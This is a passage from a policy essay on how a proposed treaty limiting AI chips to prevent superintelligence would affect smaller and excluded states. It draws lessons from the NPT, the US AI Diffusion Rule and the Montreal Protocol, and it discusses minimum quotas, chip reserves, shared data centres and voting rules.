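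Many governments have had no part in writing the rules. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives, and seven countries belonged to all of them. Scher and colleagues defend their two-member council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster. They would add other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. By that standard, Nigeria would probably not qualify, despite having more than 200 million people.

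### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the nearest precedent for a treaty that gives some states more rights than others. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that test, and no other country can. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. The treaty does not require the five to accept inspections, although each has volunteered some civilian sites.

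In return, the other members received two promises. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or target and requires no inspections.

India helped to negotiate the treaty and then refused to sign it. It wanted the nuclear powers to stop making weapons when everyone else gave up the option. It had particular reason to worry because China had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964. Its negotiator, V. C. Trivedi, complained of "atomic apartheid" in peaceful technology. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers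 Group to restrict sales. In 2008, ten years after India had tested again, the group exempted it from the main restriction, so India kept its bomb and still got the civil trade that other countries had been promised for giving up theirs.

The NPT has been fairly successful at limiting the number of nuclear powers. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 of them in the 1970s, and today there are nine. South Africa dismantled its six weapons before joining, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. American protection also helped, by giving countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

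The promise of peaceful technology has been partly kept. About 30 countries run nuclear power plants, and the IAEA helps many more use nuclear methods in medicine and farming. But exporters are reluctant to sell enrichment plants, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

The disarmament promise has the weakest record. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000, mainly because of the end of the Cold War and deals between Washington and Moscow. But all five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons, and China is building more. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty to ban nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

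Countries that accepted a small share of the world's chips in exchange for a promise of later generosity could expect similar trouble. They would do better to ask for numbers and dates. For example, under a world ceiling of 50 million H100-equivalents, a clause raising the combined share of all countries except the United States and China from 18 to 25 per cent in five years would entitle them to another 3.5 million. They would have more to lose than the NPT's members did, because a country can prosper without nuclear weapons but may find that much harder without AI.

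### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to divide the world's access to chips. It announced a US export control called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which put almost all other countries into three tiers without giving them a chance to negotiate.

| Tier | Members | Treatment |
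|---|---|---|
| First | 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No limit on purchases |
| Second | Most other countries, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia | A national ceiling, with exceptions |
| Third | China, Russia and others already under American restrictions | Existing bans, with tighter controls |

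According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), the ceiling for each second-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 did not count toward the ceiling. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said governments could double their ceiling by aligning their export control, clean energy and technology security policies with those of the United States.

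The exceptions were generous. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and didn't count against the ceiling. A company based in a second-tier country could apply for a trusted status that let it buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Trusted companies from the United States and its closest allies could put up to 7 per cent of their worldwide AI computing in any one second-tier country. Outlook Business' *Will American curbs on AI chip exports hurt India's AI Mission* says that American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and could put no more than a quarter outside the first tier. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* says that chips exported to trusted companies did not count against the host country's allocation.

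India could therefore have hosted many chips without owning many. If Google held 5 million H100-equivalents, it could have installed 350,000 of them in India, seven times as many as all buyers under India's national ceiling could import combined.

The ceiling also took no account of population, allowing one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg, which was also in the second tier. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) points out that the ceiling was a three-year total that did not renew each year, and that buyers could not plan beyond 2027 because Washington had set no limits for later years. Better chips would use it up faster. An executive at an American chip company told the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that roughly 17,000 next-generation chips would reach it. If the world's stock grew from 20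 million to 50 million H100-equivalents in a year, 50,000 would fall from 0.25 to 0.1 per cent of the total.

Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the second tier. Members of the European Parliament objected that this split the single market, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). Two members of the European Commission called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. A short analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025) found the criteria for the first tier unclear and questioned the exclusion of Israel and Switzerland.

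Poland was using less than 10 per cent of its ceiling. Its deputy digital affairs minister, Dariusz Standerski, said the limit would not hold the country back that year or the next but was a long-term problem. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) also quotes Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist at the University of Warsaw, who took the rule to mean that second-tier countries should "forget about developing their own superintelligence". The Polish government disliked being in the lower tier even though the limit did not yet constrain it, much as Japan's admirals had disliked their ratio.

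Indian ministries began to study how US curbs on AI chip exports would affect their national AI programme, according to the Financial Express' *Govt looking at impact of US curbs on AI chip export* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment reports a predominant Indian view that the rule would hamper AI model development in India and American companies' plans to build there. By contrast, a column in Business Standard argued that Indian companies could earn trusted status if the government stopped technology from leaking to Russia, China and Iran, and that trusted foreign companies would bring AI knowledge to the country.

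The rule never fully took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Associated Press' *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reports that Nvidia and AMD had argued the restrictions could push countries towards Chinese technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily rely on America for AI.

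The episode shows that governments resent a low rank even when it does them little harm at first. It is weaker evidence that they can change their rank, because some of the world's richest companies wanted the same outcome. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that second-tier countries would turn to open-source AI, with China as its leading supplier, but the rule did not last long enough to test this.

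According to Morrison Foerster, the United States did not formally remove most of the rule until 19 November 2026, and the same document imposed new licence requirements on Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries.

### States outside the treaty

The treaty draft published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would be much harsher on states that did not join than the Diffusion Rule was on its second tier. Under Article I, only parties could own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Under Article VI, parties would by default refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the equipment to make them.

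Article VI also forbids parties from selling non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, unless the treaty's agency authorises and tracks the sale. Manufacturers have used that process since about 2011, so the definition covers the main processor in almost every smartphone. Read literally, the draft would require a small country that had not signed to get the agency's permission to import smartphones from parties.

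The drafters' reason is that one superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange, and they note that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the NPT and that North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues add that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect nearly all other states to join, some for security and access to AI infrastructure and others under pressure from sanctions.

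One objection is based on sovereign equality, the first principle of the UN Charter. Under the law of treaties, an agreement cannot bind a state without its consent. The parties may refuse to trade with an outsider, at least if they can justify this under the security exception in world trade rules. But they have no obvious right to stop it from running chips it already owns or has made itself.

Force is even harder to justify. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. The draft would let any party act on "credible evidence", and its council would review the action only afterwards. Any party is unlikely to bomb a data centre in the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons, so small countries without them would face most of the danger.

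If the draft is right about superintelligence, one government's refusal could kill everyone, including its own citizens, and it would be strange to let that government decide. But this argument doesn't justify restricting phones. It also doesn't justify refusing eight AI chips to a hospital in a non-signatory country, when the draft lets parties keep unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100s. Sellers could allow small purchases and track the national total.

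The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a better model. It restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that had not joined, but it also gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. The threat of a trade ban was not enough to bring in China and India, the two largest holdouts. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay for the switch to substitutes, and both countries joined within two years. Eventually every UN member did. AI chips are a harder case because they have no good substitute, so the compensation would have to include access to computing.

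Exclusion will also become harder to maintain. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models a capability that becomes cheaper to reproduce after someone first demonstrates it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, and demand rises further above the level of access the regime will tolerate. A treaty that relied on denial would therefore need more policing every year.

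### Who has something to bargain with

A few smaller states could stop or badly slow the production of AI chips. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory. Japanese companies make nearly all the photoresist (a light-sensitive coating) needed for the most advanced lithography. Any cap on production would need inspectors in these countries' factories, so their governments could ask for seats on the council or larger quotas in return.

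But they cannot use this power freely. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States can also block sales, and under American pressure the Dutch government has not let the company ship its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. Suppliers that restrict exports may also lose their position as buyers develop alternatives. In 2019, during a dispute connected with wartime forced labour, Japan restricted exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea, which responded by paying its companies to develop their own supplies.

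Taiwan is probably the most important supplier, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, and Beijing would surely object to its signing a treaty. Taiwan is not a member of the IAEA either, but the agency has inspected its nuclear plants for decades under an arrangement that includes the United States. A chip treaty could allow similar inspections of TSMC's factories, but Taiwan would then be subject to rules on which it had no vote.

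Countries that host data centres have less leverage. A host could seize the chips in its buildings, but it could not replace them as they wore out.

Malaysia's reaction to the American rule of November 2026 shows this weakness. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, yet its trade minister told operators to comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Less than a week earlier, he had said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). By 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on other investors (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). Washington can still refuse to license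 chips for those investors, so his position may not help them much.

Neighbouring states were no more defiant. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Singapore stressed its respect for other countries' laws, Indonesia asked its industry about the likely effects, and a Thai vice minister promised closer scrutiny of data centres. Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier that year and found server racks without their processors.

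The Gulf states have done better because they have money and cheap energy. In April 2025 CNAS (2025) recommended keeping something like a cap on the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which it thought could overtake the United States. That November the US Commerce Department instead authorised one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which is well over 50,000 H100-equivalents for each company. In January 2026 the Emirates and Qatar joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains. Governments that can get chips this way have little reason to campaign for a general right to them.

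Most African, Latin American and Pacific states have nothing that chipmakers need, but they have territory where someone could hide a data centre. This gives them more influence as a treaty's size threshold for clusters falls. The United States might spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents in Chad by satellite, but it would need help from Chad's police, customs officers and electricity company to find a site with 100. A treaty covering very small clusters would have to give every government a reason to look for them.

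### Exemptions and guaranteed supplies

One answer to the inequality is a minimum quota. Suppose each of the 190 or so smaller states could hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, whatever the great powers agreed between themselves. Together they could hold 1.9 million, less than 4 per cent of a world stock of 50 million. Most would take years to reach their quota, since 10,000 chips at $30,000 each cost $300 million.

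This minimum would have to exempt states from cuts but not from inspection, because 10,000 H100s can do 10^24 FLOP of training in three days. Larger states could also exploit it. A Chinese or American company could rent 10,000 chips from each of 50 small countries and gain the use of 500,000 chips, half of State B's stock in the two-state example. Counting large rentals against the user's quota would prevent this.

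Smuggling is another danger. Business Standard mentions reports that an Indian company bought 1,100 Nvidia chips in Malaysia and resold them to Russian buyers for $300 million. That is over $270,000 each, so the units were probably eight-chip servers. If 190 governments had the right to import chips, smugglers would go through the country with the weakest customs service.

A guaranteed supply, modelled on the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, would address the fear of being cut off. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett, if governments would add $100 million. They did, and the bank opened in Kazakhstan in 2017. In 2019 it received enough uranium to run a large reactor for about three years. A country can buy fuel at the market price if political or other exceptional events have interrupted its normal supply and it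 is in good standing with inspectors. Some developing countries feared they would have to give up their right to enrich uranium in return, but the final rules did not require this. No country is known to have used the bank.

Chips would be harder to store than uranium. A reserve of 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion and, if the chips last five years, would lose about $300 million in value each year in a warehouse. It would make more sense to run the chips in an ordinary data centre and give a country that had been cut off the first claim on them. The reserve would most help countries that rent computing, because they can lose all access within a minute, while a country that owns its chips can keep using them for years after an embargo begins.

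The guarantee would be worth little if Washington could block it. American export rules apply to American chips anywhere in the world, so the United States would have to approve transfers from the reserve in advance. It would also have to accept someone else's judgement that a country had lost its supply for a reason other than breaking the treaty. The fuel bank's donors accepted such terms for one reactor's fuel. They might be less willing to accept them for computing that could help a hostile government plan cyberattacks, so the reserve should probably run only finished models for civil purposes.

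### Shared data centres

Small states could also own computing together. Half of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, belongs to the European Union's supercomputing programme. The other half belongs to a group of European countries, which divide it according to what each paid.

Suppose 50 African states bought 50,000 H100s for $1.5 billion, or $30 million per state, and kept them in one building. Each state could use 1,000 chips all year or the whole cluster for a week. Either would provide about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, four times what DeepSeek-V3 took to train. That would be enough to train models for languages that American and Chinese companies neglect, although the Scher draft would ban runs that large. Sharing a site would also mean that inspectors had one building to visit instead of 50.

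The main difficulty is that the host could cut the power or favour its own researchers. Members would want a treaty that protected their access, as CERN, the European physics laboratory, has with Switzerland and France. They would also need to get on well enough to share a timetable, which may be easier than it sounds. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan built around a powerful X-ray source, has had Iran, Israel and the Palestinian Authority among its members.

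Armies would not run secret work on a neighbouring state's computers, so a shared centre would not meet their needs. Governments that want chips mainly for defence would still press for a national quota.

### Votes and expiry dates

The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives small states a good deal of formal power. Every party has one vote in a general conference, which elects ten of the council's 15 members. The council decides most matters by simple majority, and its five permanent members have no veto, so eight elected members could order an inspection in Nevada against the wishes of all five. The US Senate would be very unlikely to ratify a treaty that allowed this. A later version by Scher and colleagues has only the United States and China on the council, which they say reflects "underlying geopolitical realities".

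The Montreal Protocol's fund uses a compromise between these two designs. Developing and industrial countries each have seven seats on its committee. If the members cannot agree, a decision requires two thirds of all votes and a majority in each group. A chip treaty could use the same rule for minimum quotas, the reserve and shared data centres, and leave inspections of the great powers to another procedure. This would give small states real control over the parts of the treaty that matter most to them.

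Smaller and excluded states already have votes at the United Nations, but these give them little influence over chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi noted a voluntary charter on spreading access to AI.

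China has proposed another forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang announced in July 2025 and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as a way to share AI with developing countries and has not offered to limit its own chips there. China's interests may change if a treaty gives it a privileged place. China denounced the NPT as discriminatory for years before joining in 1992 as one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

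An expiry date would let smaller states renegotiate a bad deal. The NPT originally had one, and its members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. This gave states without nuclear weapons some leverage in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for stronger reviews, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. No such zone exists, and members can no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse. The draft treaty on superintelligence would be permanent, with a review every three years, and any party could block amendments to its main text. Small states could therefore veto changes, but so could the great powers, which could keep a division that favoured them.

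Letting the whole treaty expire would be dangerous, because rivals would start to prepare for the end before it came. The parties could make the inspections and the limits on training permanent, and let only the division of chips expire every five years. Since most of the chips would have worn out by then, a new division would not require anyone to scrap many. If the parties could not agree on new quotas, the old ones could continue while the small states' minimum rose automatically by, say, a tenth each year, which would give the United States and China some reason to resume negotiations.
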